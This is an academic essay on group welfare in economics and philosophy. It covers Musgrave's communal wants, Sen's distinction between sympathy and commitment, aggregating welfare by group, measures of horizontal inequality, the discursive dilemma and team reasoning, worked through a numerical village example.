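Economists have had a similar difficulty with government budgets. Richard Musgrave noticed that governments provide some things that markets could sell, such as education, health care and basic nutrition. In *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959), he said that these things satisfy "merit wants", which society considers too important to leave to the market. Buchanan and others objected that this was paternalistic. Many economists tried to explain merit wants away by supposing that people are misinformed or irrational, or that one person's utility depends on what others consume.

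Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave and the Idea of Community*, traces how Musgrave came to prefer a different explanation of merit goods. In the 1976 edition of their textbook, he and his wife, the economist Peggy Musgrave, suggested that people who have lived together for a long time develop common concerns. Two such people may join in defending "their" territory or the beauty of "their" countryside, even though each wants to choose apples and oranges independently. The 1980 edition called these concerns "communal wants" and connected them with the welfare of the group as a whole. By 1987 Musgrave was using them to explain merit goods. In his account, members of a community accept certain values even when their personal preferences differ, and may therefore support public spending they would not have chosen for themselves. His examples included historic sites, national holidays, the environment,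 learning and the arts.

This doesn't fit the formula for vᵢ very well. A resident might enjoy a sports hall more than a restored church, but accept that the church matters to the town and vote to restore it. An economist who relies on the formula would say that the church must add more to her utility. Musgrave (1996) denied that one could deal with communal concerns this way, by letting people's utilities depend on one another. Yet he also denied that the state or community "as such" could want anything, and he had rejected the idea of society as an organism since his dissertation in 1937. On his view, only individuals have wants, but they have some as private individuals and others as members of a community.

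One way to represent this is to give each person two rankings, one for each kind of want. Social choice theory can handle such a person only after someone has decided which ranking to use, or how to combine them. Musgrave never worked this out. As Desmarais-Tremblay says, he did not offer a complete alternative to individualistic welfare economics.

Musgrave began to rethink merit goods in the 1970s, before he attended the Canberra workshop. Taylor held a similar view, but Desmarais-Tremblay finds no evidence that Musgrave then knew his work or that of other critics of liberal individualism. Much of Musgrave's idea goes back to the German economists he had read as a young man. One of them, Adolph Wagner, wrote in the nineteenth century about communal needs that arise from living together, such as public hygiene in crowded cities.

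Friedrich Hayek warned in 1944 that a ruling elite can use talk of communal needs to impose its own preferences, and Musgrave himself called the idea dangerous when abused. In Bind, for example, Ana and Ben could say that staying is one of the village's values, and that Caro accepts it as a member whatever she personally wants. An economist who looks only at preferences would notice that Caro wants to leave. Anyone who uses community values therefore needs evidence that the members really accept them. Musgrave thought in 1959 that voting should provide this evidence in a democracy.

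### Support that comes at a cost

Musgrave's 1987 article drew on Amartya Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools". Sen distinguished two ways people can be concerned about others. *Sympathy* affects a person's own welfare. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, stopping the torture benefits you too. *Commitment* can lead people to choose something that they expect to make them worse off. If the torture doesn't make you feel any worse but you think it wrong and are ready to help stop it, you are acting from commitment.

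Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he has. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to a rule of good manners, and would have been giving something up.

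People often feel committed to their groups. Suppose Ana would grieve for the village, while Ben would be happier elsewhere but thinks he ought to help keep it going. Both vote for Stay. For Ana, the formula correctly adds 2 points to her well-being in Stay, bringing it to 7. Ben's well-being is still 5 in Stay and 6 in Leave. An economist who inferred his welfare from his vote might also put it at 7 in Stay, and would then record a one-point gain when Ben is sacrificing a point.

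The mistake gets larger when saving the village costs money. If a tax takes 0.9 points from each villager, the formula gives everyone 6.1 in Stay, which is still better than 6 in Leave. This is correct if all three are like Ana. If they are all like Ben, each actually has 4.1, which is 1.9 points less than in Leave. It may still be right to keep the village because they all voted for it, but the reason would then be that people should have a say in what happens to their village, not that they benefit.

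This assumes that Ben can get what he wants without being better off. On the broadest desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, he can't, because the village's survival satisfies one of his desires. On that theory, all commitment becomes something like sympathy, and β has the same meaning for everyone. But the theory makes it very hard to explain how anyone could knowingly sacrifice their own good and succeed in what they were trying to do. It seems more plausible that Ben's vote shows what he thinks is right, and that how well he is doing is a separate question.

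### Preferences that may not count

Some of a person's real feelings about others may not deserve a place in the social ranking. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams, Harsanyi argued that society should ignore antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill between members of one moral community, and that the hostile part of someone's personality should be excluded from that community. This matters for group loyalty, which often includes rivalry. If Ana is proud of her village partly because the next village is poorer, Harsanyi would count her pleasure in her own village's success but not her pleasure in the other village's poverty.

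The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He separated *personal* preferences, about what one will have oneself, from *external* preferences, about what others will have. His example is a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If their preferences count, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from those of his admirers. Dworkin called this a form of double counting and objected that it denies people equal treatment, even though the admirers mean well. Harsanyi later excluded benevolent external preferences too, because people with many well-wishers would otherwise count for more than people with few.

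The objection applies to the village. Suppose 1,000 people in a distant city like to think that such places still exist, and that each has a β of just 0.01. The village's survival gives each of them 0.1 points, or 100 in total. If we set aside their own attachment to the village, Ana, Ben and Caro would gain only three points between them by leaving, so the city people's mild fondness would be enough to justify keeping them there. An equally good village that nobody had heard of would get no such protection.

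But a rule against external preferences might also remove much of what the individualist wanted to include. Ana's wish to live among people who speak her dialect seems personal, while her wish that they keep speaking it after she moves away seems external. In practice the two kinds of preference are often hard to separate, as Dworkin admitted about other cases. They are even harder to separate for Taylor's common goods. Ana cannot enjoy a village festival unless Ben and Caro take part, so even her personal preference for it is partly a preference about what they do. A more limited rule would count the attachments of people who live in the village and ignore those of spectators, such as the city people. But someone would have to defend that boundary, especially for villagers who have moved away and still feel that they belong.

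### When members stop caring

Once β falls to zero, the village's good no longer affects the ranking. Its effect shrinks gradually if people stop caring one at a time. If only Caro stops caring, the total is 19 for Stay and 18 for Leave. If Ben stops too, Stay falls to 17 and Leave ranks higher.

Individualists can accept this. They may say there is no reason to keep up a tradition that nobody values any more. It is harder to accept when the policy itself makes people stop caring. Suppose the villagers care about the village as long as they live there, but stop caring about it a few years after leaving. If they stay, they judge that staying is better, by 7 to 6. If they leave, they no longer count the loss of the village and judge that leaving was better, by 6 to 5.

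Whichever they do, they will be glad they did it. A government that wanted to close the village could move everyone out and wait for them to be glad they had left.

We could avoid this by using people's attitudes from before the decision. But those attitudes may themselves result from an earlier policy, such as punishing schoolchildren for speaking the dialect. Taylor's argument is most useful here. If a culture shapes what people can value, we cannot measure its loss only by asking people whom that loss has already changed.

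### Counting the village twice

A holist might respond by keeping the members' attachment in the formula and adding the separate group term as well. With β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, this gives

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + 0.5g = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + 1.1g.

The total weight on the village's good is now 1.1, of which 0.6 comes from the members and 0.5 from the separate term. Stay scores 26, Leave 18 and Bind 26. Officials could impose losses of up to 11 points in total to save the village, whereas the members' attachment alone would have justified only 6.

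The conflict with the Pareto principle also returns. Suppose life elsewhere improves, so that everyone's well-being in Leave is 8. All three are now better off leaving, even after allowing for their attachment, because staying gives them only 7. But Stay still scores higher, at 26 against 24 for Leave.

What β represents determines whether the village counts twice for the same reason. Ana's grief is a harm to her, and if the village also matters for its own sake, its end is bad in two ways. We can count both, just as we can count a man's death as bad for him and for his widow. But Ben votes for Stay because he thinks the village matters, and λ is supposed to express that same judgment, so adding 2 points for his commitment and then adding λg counts one reason twice.

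It seems better to choose λ by imagining that nobody would mind if the village ended, and then to add the well-being that people would lose. A careful observer might instead fix the total weight first, at 0.8 for example, and set λ to whatever remains after subtracting the members' 0.6. But λ would then rise as the villagers stopped caring, so their feelings would make no difference to the ranking.

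### When the village and its members affect each other

So far *g* has not depended on how the members are doing. If a group does better when its members do, and they do better when it does, each side of the calculation needs the other. As an illustration, let

wᵢ = pᵢ + b·w_G

w_G = m + a·(w₁ + … + wₙ),

where pᵢ is the part of a person's well-being that does not depend on the group's, m is the part of the group's that does not depend on its members', and a and b measure how strongly each affects the other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

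w_G = (m + aP) / (1 − abn),

where P is the sum of the p's.

For Stay, let each pᵢ be 5 and m be 10, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Then abn is 0.3, w_G is 17.5/0.7 = 25, and each villager has 5 + 5 = 10. We can reach the same answer in rounds, starting with the village at 10:

| Round | Village | Each villager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 23.65 | 9.73 |
| Limit | 25 | 10 |

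The villagers' 7 in the first round comes from the simpler formula. After that, each increase is 0.3 times the one before, so the increases shrink toward zero.

They don't die away if abn is 1 or more. With the same a and b, a village of ten people has an abn of exactly 1, and the equations have no solution. With twenty people, the algebra gives w_G = −60, which would mean that a successful village whose members have good lives was doing terribly, while the round-by-round numbers grow without limit. One remedy is to make the village's good depend on its members' average well-being. If A is the weight on the average, the condition becomes Ab < 1, whatever the size of the village.

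The feedback also makes villagers count for more than hermits. If Ana's pᵢ rises by one point, the village gains about 0.71, and each villager, including Ana, gains about 0.14 from that. The villagers' total rises by about 1.43, while the same benefit to a hermit would add only 1. This is fair if belonging to a group spreads benefits in this way. If a and b are only guesses, the feedback gives extra weight to people who belong to groups for no good reason.

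In Bind, P is again 15, so w_G is again 25 and the village adds 5 points to each person's well-being. Ana and Ben have 12, and Caro has 6. In Leave there is no longer a village to add anything, so everyone has 6. Caro therefore appears no worse off held in the village than she would be if she left, because the equations include the same benefit from its success for her as for the neighbours who are holding her there. If she gets nothing from that success, her own b should be zero, and her well-being in Bind is again 1.

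## Aggregating person by person or group by group

Groups can also affect a social ranking when they have no welfare of their own. Under the rules discussed here, only people have welfare, whereas in the extension of Harsanyi's theorem the village counted as a further member of society. But these rules involve calculating a figure for each group before comparing policies, and this step can change which policy ranks highest.

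*Two-stage aggregation* calculates a value for each group from its members' well-being, and then a social value from the group values. With m groups, this gives

G_k = f(well-being of the members of group k)

S = h(G₁, G₂, …, G_m).

Suppose group A has eight members and group B has two. Policy P gives each member of A one unit of well-being, and policy Q gives each member of B three units.

| Policy | Each member of A | Each member of B | Sum over persons | Average of the two group means |
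|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |

P has the larger sum, but Q has the larger average of the group means. The rankings differ because each member of A has a weight of 1/16 in the average of the means and each member of B has a weight of 1/4, so one person in B counts as much as four people in A. These weights do not depend on need and would be the same if both members of B were millionaires.

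All the weights are positive, so the rule satisfies the weak Pareto principle as long as the groups stay fixed. But it violates *anonymity*, the requirement that a state is just as good if two people swap their levels of well-being.

### Redrawing the groups

The ten people can keep exactly the same well-being under each policy while someone divides them up differently.

| Division | Average of means under P | Average of means under Q |
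|---|---|---|
| All 8 of A; both of B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 of A; the other 4 of A with both of B | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 4 of A with 1 of B; 4 of A with 1 of B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Q wins under the original division and P wins under the other two. When the groups are of equal size, the average of their means equals the average over persons. Weighting each group's mean by its population makes this true for groups of any size, but then the division into groups no longer affects the result.

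The conflict with the Pareto principle returns if a policy can change who belongs to which group. Suppose that one region has two residents with welfare levels of 10 and 6, and another has two at 4 and 2. The regional means are 8 and 3, which average 5.5. If a border change moves the person at 6 into the poorer region, the means become 10 and 4, and their average rises to 7, although nobody is better off. Even if the border change also lowered everyone's welfare by one point, the average would be 6, and the rule would still rank the change above leaving the border alone.

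The result of a vote can also depend on how voters are grouped. Suppose four of nine voters want a bridge. The voters are split into three districts of three, each district decides by majority, and the majority of districts wins. The bridge wins if two supporters live in each of two districts, but loses if three live in one district and the fourth in another. In *Consistent representative democracy*, Chambers looks for rules that give the same result whether they count votes directly or through districts. If such a rule is also anonymous and always follows a unanimous vote, it works as if each voter could veto certain options. One example is a rule that requires everyone's consent to the bridge, since a single opponent blocks it however the voters are divided.

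Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, finds that for votes between two options, a rule of this kind must either ignore the size of each side or give a different outcome for every different proportion of votes. Majority rule does neither, because 51% and 99% support produce the same outcome and 49% produces a different one. Dividing a budget in proportion to votes would qualify if each district's result were weighted by its population. Software that scores a statement by its support in each of several opinion groups faces the same problem.

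### When each group can be judged on its own

Another reason to work group by group is that it seems unnecessary to consider people whom a decision doesn't affect. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1999) surveys what follows from this idea within welfarism. Its condition is that if a change affects only some people's well-being, its ranking must not depend on how well off everyone else is. Economists call this kind of condition *separability*.

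Some reasonable-looking rules do not meet it. One rule, which corresponds to the Gini index of inequality, multiplies the well-being of the best-off of three people by 1, the middle person's by 3 and the worst-off person's by 5, then adds the results. Suppose that Ana and Ben can have either 4 each or 3 and 6, and that the choice does not affect Caro. The rule's ranking of the two options still depends on Caro's level. If she is at 10, the equal option totals 42 and the unequal option 43, so the unequal option is better. If she is at 0, the equal option totals 16 and the unequal option 15, so the equal option is better.

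Blackorby and colleagues report that for three or more people, only one family of rules satisfies separability together with anonymity, continuity and the strong Pareto principle (a change is better if someone gains and nobody loses). These rules rank states by

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g is any continuous function that rises with well-being. They call the family *generalised utilitarianism*. If g(w) is just w, the rule is ordinary utilitarianism. If g is the square root, the rule is a form of prioritarianism.

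A much weaker condition leads to the same family. It requires only that the well-being of people who are already dead make no difference if their lives are the same in both options. This seems hard to deny, since a decision about pensions surely shouldn't depend on how happy the Romans were. But Pareto indifference lets us replace any state with another in which everyone has the same lifetime well-being and different dates of birth. We can therefore compare two states as if all the unaffected people had lived and died long ago, so if the well-being of the dead makes no difference, neither does the well-being of anyone else who is unaffected.

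Rules in this family also allow two-stage aggregation in which the boundaries between groups don't matter. Take a group with members at 1 and 9, and let g be the square root. The group's total is 1 + 3 = 4, the same as if both members were at 4. Blackorby and colleagues call this level the group's *representative utility*. If a third person is at 16, society's total is 8 whether the two members are counted at their actual levels or both at 4. Each member is assigned the representative utility, so a group's size still counts. The requirement that such substitutions never matter, together with anonymity, continuity and strong Pareto, again leads to generalised utilitarianism.

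This convenience has a drawback for anyone who cares how well off groups are relative to each other. Suppose there are two groups of two people, and a benefit would raise both members of one group from 1 to 2. Every rule in the family gives the benefit the same value whether the members of the other group are at 1 or at 9. A square-root rule gives priority to people at 1 because 1 is low, regardless of how far they are behind others.

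Anonymity is an obstacle too. In one society, both members of one group have welfare 9 and both members of the other have welfare 1. In a second society, each group has one person at 9 and one at 1. The inequality might come from a caste system in the first society and from luck alone in the second. Both societies have two people at 9 and two at 1, so every anonymous welfarist rule must rank them equally.

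### The case for caring about gaps between groups

In *Horizontal Inequalities*, the development economist Stewart (2002) argues that economists pay too little attention to *horizontal inequality*, which is inequality between groups whose members share a cultural identity, such as ethnicity or religion. *Vertical inequality*, the usual kind, is inequality between individuals or households ranked from top to bottom.

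Most of Stewart's reasons concern individuals. People find work and opportunities largely through contacts in their own group, so a talented member of a poor group starts with a disadvantage that help for individuals may not remove. People's self-esteem may also depend on how their group is doing. As an example of more direct harm, Stewart cites Protestants shouting at Catholic girls on their way to school in Belfast in 2001. But her main concern is violence, because political leaders can mobilise people more easily when economic or political inequalities coincide with cultural differences. She wants governments to add group equality to their other aims, and accepts that it may sometimes conflict with equality between individuals.

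A generalised utilitarian can accept all these reasons. If members of a poor group feel humiliated, their well-being is already lower, and the sum will include the loss. The size of the gap then matters because it affects people's well-being, much as the village's fortunes mattered because its members were attached to it.

Jayadev and Reddy (2019) go further, suggesting that avoiding systematic differences between groups may have intrinsic importance. *Social groups and normative individualism* takes a middle position. It accepts normative individualism as a claim about the foundations of ethics, but holds that groups can still be irreducible subjects of concern in judgments about justice because of their effects on the future. This may be reasonable for a caste whose low status will harm people not yet born, since nobody can list those people individually now, though the reason still depends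 on harm to people.

If the gap does matter for its own sake, a rule can subtract it. For two groups of two, let

S = total well-being − |mean of A − mean of B|.

The society with a caste system scores 20 − 8 = 12, and the one with only luck scores 20. While A is ahead, a point for one of its members adds half a point to S, and a point for a member of B adds one and a half. Both effects are positive, so the rule satisfies weak Pareto. A separate term for the group good could not guarantee this, because it varied independently of people's well-being. But the penalty has to be moderate. If we multiplied the gap by 3, taking five points from each member of A and a tiny amount from each member of B could count as an improvement.

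Concern for groups can also conflict with concern for individuals. Subramanian (2004), in *Social Groups and Economic Poverty*, points to such conflicts in the measurement of poverty. In an invented example, group A has incomes of 20 and 4, and group B has incomes of 6 and 6. If someone in B gives one unit to the poorer member of A, both end up with 5, and almost any measure of inequality between individuals will fall. But A's mean rises from 12 to 12.5 while B's falls from 6 to 5.5, so the gap between the groups widens.

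Subramanian responds with a flexible poverty index that trades off equality between individuals against equality between groups. Stewart, Brown and Mancini (2010), in *Monitoring and measuring horizontal inequalities*, prefer to measure inequality between groups separately, because a combined index can hide which kind of inequality has changed. Their approach seems better for describing a society, but a government choosing between policies still has to make the trade-off.

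### Splitting the Theil index

Economists often measure inequality between groups as a part of total inequality. The Theil index, named after the economist Henri Theil, suits this purpose. For n people with incomes yᵢ and a mean income of μ, it is

T = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ/μ) ln(yᵢ/μ).

It is zero when everyone has the same income. If group k has a mean income of μ_k, a share s_k of all income and an internal Theil index of T_k, then

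T = Σ s_k T_k + Σ s_k ln(μ_k/μ).

The first sum is inequality within groups. The second is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's mean income.

Suppose that four people have incomes of 9, 3, 3 and 1, so that the mean is 4. If the people with 9 and 3 form one group and those with 3 and 1 form the other, the groups have means of 6 and 2 and hold 75% and 25% of the income. The between-group part is

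0.75 ln(1.5) + 0.25 ln(0.5) ≈ 0.131.

Each group has an internal index of about 0.131 as well, so the within-group part is also 0.131 and the total is 0.262.

| Groups | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3; 3 and 1 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.262 |
| 9 and 1; 3 and 3 | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.262 |
| 6 and 6; 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.131 |

Regrouping the same four incomes reduces the between-group share from half to about 12% but leaves the total unchanged. The Theil index itself therefore gives no more weight to inequality between groups than any other anonymous measure does. A government that objected more to inequality from the caste system than to inequality from the lottery would have to give the between-group part extra weight.

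In the last row, incomes within each group have become equal. The gap between the groups hasn't changed, and the between-group part is still 0.131, but it now makes up all the inequality instead of half. Stewart and colleagues therefore warn against using the between-group *share* to judge how serious group inequality is.

Few measures split this neatly. Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, proved that among measures that don't depend on the units of income, only the Theil index does so with income shares as weights. With population shares as weights, only the mean log deviation does, as Komarova (2026) explains in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*. The Gini coefficient generally cannot be split in either way. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, required only that total inequality can be calculated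 from the size, mean and inequality of each group. Like separability, even this weaker condition leads to a sum, since it allows only measures that split additively and rescaled versions of them.

### Weights and boundaries in practice

Inequality between groups can appear to rise or fall depending on whether the groups are weighted equally or by population. Stewart and colleagues compared the mean incomes of South Africa's four racial groups from 1970 to 2000. They found that inequality rose after 1975 with equal weights but fell with population weights. Black South Africans, the poorest group, had become a larger part of the population, so the national mean grew more slowly than any group's mean. The unweighted measure compares each group with that national mean but ignores the groups' changing sizes. The weighted result is more believable here because the gap between black and white incomes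 had narrowed.

Comparisons between groups also depend on how each group is summarised. In South African census data for 1996 and 2001, the gap between black and white mean incomes narrowed. But Stewart and colleagues used averages that give more weight to low incomes, much as the square-root rule does, and found that the gap between poor black and poor white people widened.

Researchers must also decide who belongs to each group. In a survey of Roma people in Eastern Europe that Stewart and colleagues cite, 90.8% said they felt Roma, but only 47.9% said they had declared it in the census. Discrimination can strengthen a group's identity, so the boundaries may partly result from the inequality researchers want to measure. Stewart and colleagues recommend trying several classifications. In Guatemala, indigenous people are worst off on nearly every measure however one defines the group, which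 makes the finding much more reliable than one that depends on a single definition.

### Persons and peoples in the European Parliament

Some institutions deliberately count both people and groups. The Treaty on European Union gives each member country between 6 and 96 seats in the European Parliament. Larger countries must have more seats than smaller ones, but fewer per inhabitant. In the Parliament elected in 2024, Germany has 96 of the 720 seats for about 84 million people, and Malta has 6 for just over half a million. Each German member represents roughly 875,000 people and each Maltese member about 90,000.

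A simple formula of this kind would give a country with p inhabitants

b + p/d

seats, where b is the number that every country receives and d is the number of inhabitants for each further seat. Setting b at zero would count only persons, and making d extremely large would count only countries. National governments have settled the actual numbers by negotiation, so no single formula explains them.

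None of this requires Malta itself to have well-being. As Stewart and colleagues point out about political representation in general, a minority can have its full share of seats and still lose every vote. Extra seats give the Maltese a better chance of being heard, but 6 votes out of 720 will seldom decide anything.

The result still depends on the borders. North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest German state, has about as many people as the Netherlands, which has 31 seats. If Germany's sixteen states joined the Union separately on similar terms, the other fifteen would have at least 6 seats each, and the same 84 million people would have at least 121 seats instead of 96. Countries rarely break up to gain seats in a parliament, so national borders are a safer basis for such a rule than electoral districts, which politicians can redraw before the next election.

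## What group decisions reveal about group welfare

Every formula for a group good has so far needed an outside observer to supply *g*. But many groups have councils, votes and leaders, and people describe the results as what the group thinks or wants. Economists often infer a person's utility from that person's choices, so perhaps they could infer a village's good from its council's decisions. This would work only if the council's judgments are consistent with one another and are a good guide to how well the village is doing.

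### Three votes on how the village is doing

Suppose Ana, Ben and Caro form the council. They agree that the village is doing well if and only if the school has enough pupils to stay open (*p*) and people still use the local dialect every day (*q*). They vote on *p*, on *q*, and on whether both are true.

| | *p*: school secure | *q*: dialect in use | *p and q*: village doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
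| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Caro | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's answers are consistent. A majority accepts *p*, a majority accepts *q*, and a majority denies that both are true.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts. In their example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One of the three judges accepts both points, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. The defendant wins if the judges vote on liability and loses if they vote on the two points separately.

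List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise whenever a group has to answer several connected questions. They prove that other voting rules have it too. Their theorem places three conditions on a rule that turns members' judgments into group judgments:

- the rule works for every possible combination of judgments, provided each member is rational (universal domain);
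- it makes no difference which members hold which judgments (anonymity);
- the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity).

The group's judgments must also be *complete* (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). If the propositions include *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*", no rule for two or more people meets all these requirements.

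The council's votes are enough to prove this for three people. Each of *p*, *q* and "not both" gets two votes. Under anonymity and systematicity only the number of votes matters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because *p* and *q* together imply "*p* and *q*". If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "*p* and *q*", which implies *p*, a proposition it did not accept. Adding members in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who accepts neither, extends the proof to larger odd-numbered groups. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "*p* and *q*" while half reject it, and the rule must then accept both "*p* and *q*" and its negation, or neither.

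### The price of a consistent view

The council can avoid the contradiction by voting only on *p* and *q* and deducing the rest from the results. This *premise-based procedure* gives up systematicity, because the group no longer decides every proposition in the same way. The council concludes that the village is doing well, although two of its three members think it isn't.

A group can adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make this sacrifice if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker votes against a different point, so each point passes by two votes to one. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but the premise-based procedure, which derives the decision from the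 votes on each point, commits them to it. If their opposition expresses their preferences, the decision violates the weak Pareto principle.

The decision may still be correct. If the danger is serious, the guard works, and the loss is bearable, then each worker has made one mistake and the procedure has corrected all three. But the workers might be surer of their unanimous conclusion than of any premise. They could then keep the conclusion and reject one of the premises, though they couldn't tell from the votes which one to reject. List and Pettit accept that people often disagree about what to treat as a premise.

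Other solutions are no better as a source of *g*. The council could let Ana decide everything, but its view of the village would then be Ana's view. It could instead accept only propositions with very large majorities. A threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistency when the council votes on three propositions and their negations, but in a council of three this means unanimity. Ana, Ben and Caro don't all agree on any proposition, so the council would have no opinion about how the village is doing.

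Depending on the council's rules, the same three people with the same opinions about the village can therefore produce a good report, a bad report or none at all. If an economist used these reports as *g*, a change in the rules alone could raise the village's measured welfare.

### Holism about judgment

Now suppose Caro changes her mind about the dialect and rejects both *p* and *q*. Nobody's vote on the conclusion changes, since Ana still thinks the village is doing well and the other two still think it isn't. But *q* now fails by two votes to one, so a council that votes on the premises changes its verdict from "doing well" to "not doing well".

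A group's attitude to a proposition depends on its members' attitudes to a whole set of connected propositions, and sometimes on other things the members contribute. We generally can't work it out from their attitudes to that proposition alone. Christian List calls this *holistic supervenience* in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*. The group's attitudes still depend on what its members think and do, so this does not require a group mind independent of them.

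This does not support the non-reductive view of group welfare. On the reductive view, *g* is a function of the members' well-being, not their opinions. When Caro changed her mind about the dialect, only opinions had to change. Everyone's well-being could have stayed the same, and so could the village's.

Holism about judgment and holism about welfare can also each hold without the other. A credit union might reach its decisions by a premise-based procedure but aim only to raise its members' average well-being. Its judgments would be holistic, but if its good consisted in achieving that aim, the reductive view of its welfare would be true. A language community makes no collective judgments, yet someone might think that its good goes beyond the good of its speakers.

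List's definition of an agent leaves open whether agents have welfare. It requires beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them, but neither consciousness nor any particular moral status, and in a trivial sense it includes a thermostat. Takahashi and Lee disagreed about whether a group benefits from achieving its goals. Briggs reports that List and Pettit want group agents to have more limited legal rights than individuals.

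The definition helps answer Buchanan's objection to demanding rationality of a society. List requires reasonable consistency only of groups that count as agents. We have no reason to expect it of a stampede or of the people sampled in an opinion poll.

### Asking what "we" should do

People can also decide as a group without voting. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold have developed theories of *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", whereas someone reasoning as an individual asks "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?" The team reasoner works out which combination of actions would best serve the team's objective and then does her part.

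The standard example is the Hi-Lo game, in which two players choose separately and cannot communicate. In each cell below, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other chooses Hi | Other chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You choose Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hi seems the obvious choice, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why. Each player should choose Hi if they expect the other to, but the same is true of Lo. (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are both *Nash equilibria*, meaning neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A team reasoner avoids this circular reasoning by choosing Hi because (Hi, Hi) is best for the team. *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2017) reports that people choose Hi over 90% of the time in experiments.

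Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) explain in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* that making the players care about each other does not solve the problem. Suppose you give your own payoff a weight of 60% and the other player's a weight of 40%. For you, (Hi, Hi) is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, as before, and none of the other numbers change either. Team reasoning changes how people get from what they want to a decision, whereas the formula that included the village's good in each member's well-being changed what they want.

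That does not prove that real players reason as a team, because many may just assume that others will pick the bigger number. Game theorists object that perfectly rational players have no independent reason to assume this, but ordinary players may not need one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoning goes against an individual player's interest.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
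| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

You gain a point by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two individual reasoners therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2. A team that aims for the highest average payoff ranks mutual cooperation first at 2, then one-sided defection at 1.5 and mutual defection at 1. Team reasoners therefore cooperate, and so do about half of the people who play the game once in experiments. But altruism could also explain cooperation here, because with the same 60% and 40% weights, cooperating is better for you whatever the other player does.

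### What the team should aim at

The average payoff is the simplest team objective, but it can require one member to give up their entire payoff for another. Suppose we change one number in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the first player gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator. The total payoff of this outcome is 5, while that of mutual cooperation is 4, so the team's best plan is now for the second player to cooperate and get nothing while the first defects.

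The average also has the problem of units that Harsanyi recognised. Payoffs in game theory usually represent each player's preferences on a separate scale. In the original game, we can multiply all the first player's payoffs by 3 and add 1 to all the second player's without changing what either prefers. But mutual cooperation then totals 6 + 3 = 9, and the outcome in which only the first player defects totals 9 + 1 = 10, so the team switches from mutual cooperation to that outcome.

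Karpus and Radzvilas propose an objective that avoids both problems. They measure a player's *individual advantage* in an outcome as

(payoff − reference point) / (highest possible payoff − reference point).

The reference point is the payoff from which we measure a player's gains. *Mutual advantage* is the smallest individual advantage any player gets. The team aims to make mutual advantage as large as possible, provided no player gets less than they could have secured alone.

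In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the reference point can be the payoff of 1 that both players get if they reason individually.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Individual advantages | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 4 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only the first defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 1, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the second defects | 0, 3 | 3 | −0.25, 1 | −0.25 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

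Of these four outcomes, mutual cooperation is now the best for the team. Changing a player's units makes no difference, because the units cancel out in the fraction.

However, the team's choice depends on the reference point. In another of Karpus and Radzvilas's games, the players can reach (9, 10) or (10, 1), where the first number is the first player's payoff and the second number is the second player's. If we start from the worst result that individual reasoning might lead to, which is zero for both, the team chooses (9, 10). If we start from what each player can secure alone, which is 9 for the first player, (9, 10) brings that player no advantage. The team then has to choose (10, 1), which gives the first player one more point than (9, 10) and the second player nine fewer.

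As Karpus and Radzvilas point out, individual advantage also differs from well-being, because it measures how far someone has got towards their own best outcome in a particular game. A person choosing between two flavours of ice cream therefore counts for as much as a person whose home is at stake. Karpus and Radzvilas would rescale the numbers when we can compare people's well-being. A different problem arises when someone is indifferent between all the outcomes. That person has no gain to measure, so no outcome counts as mutually advantageous for the whole group.

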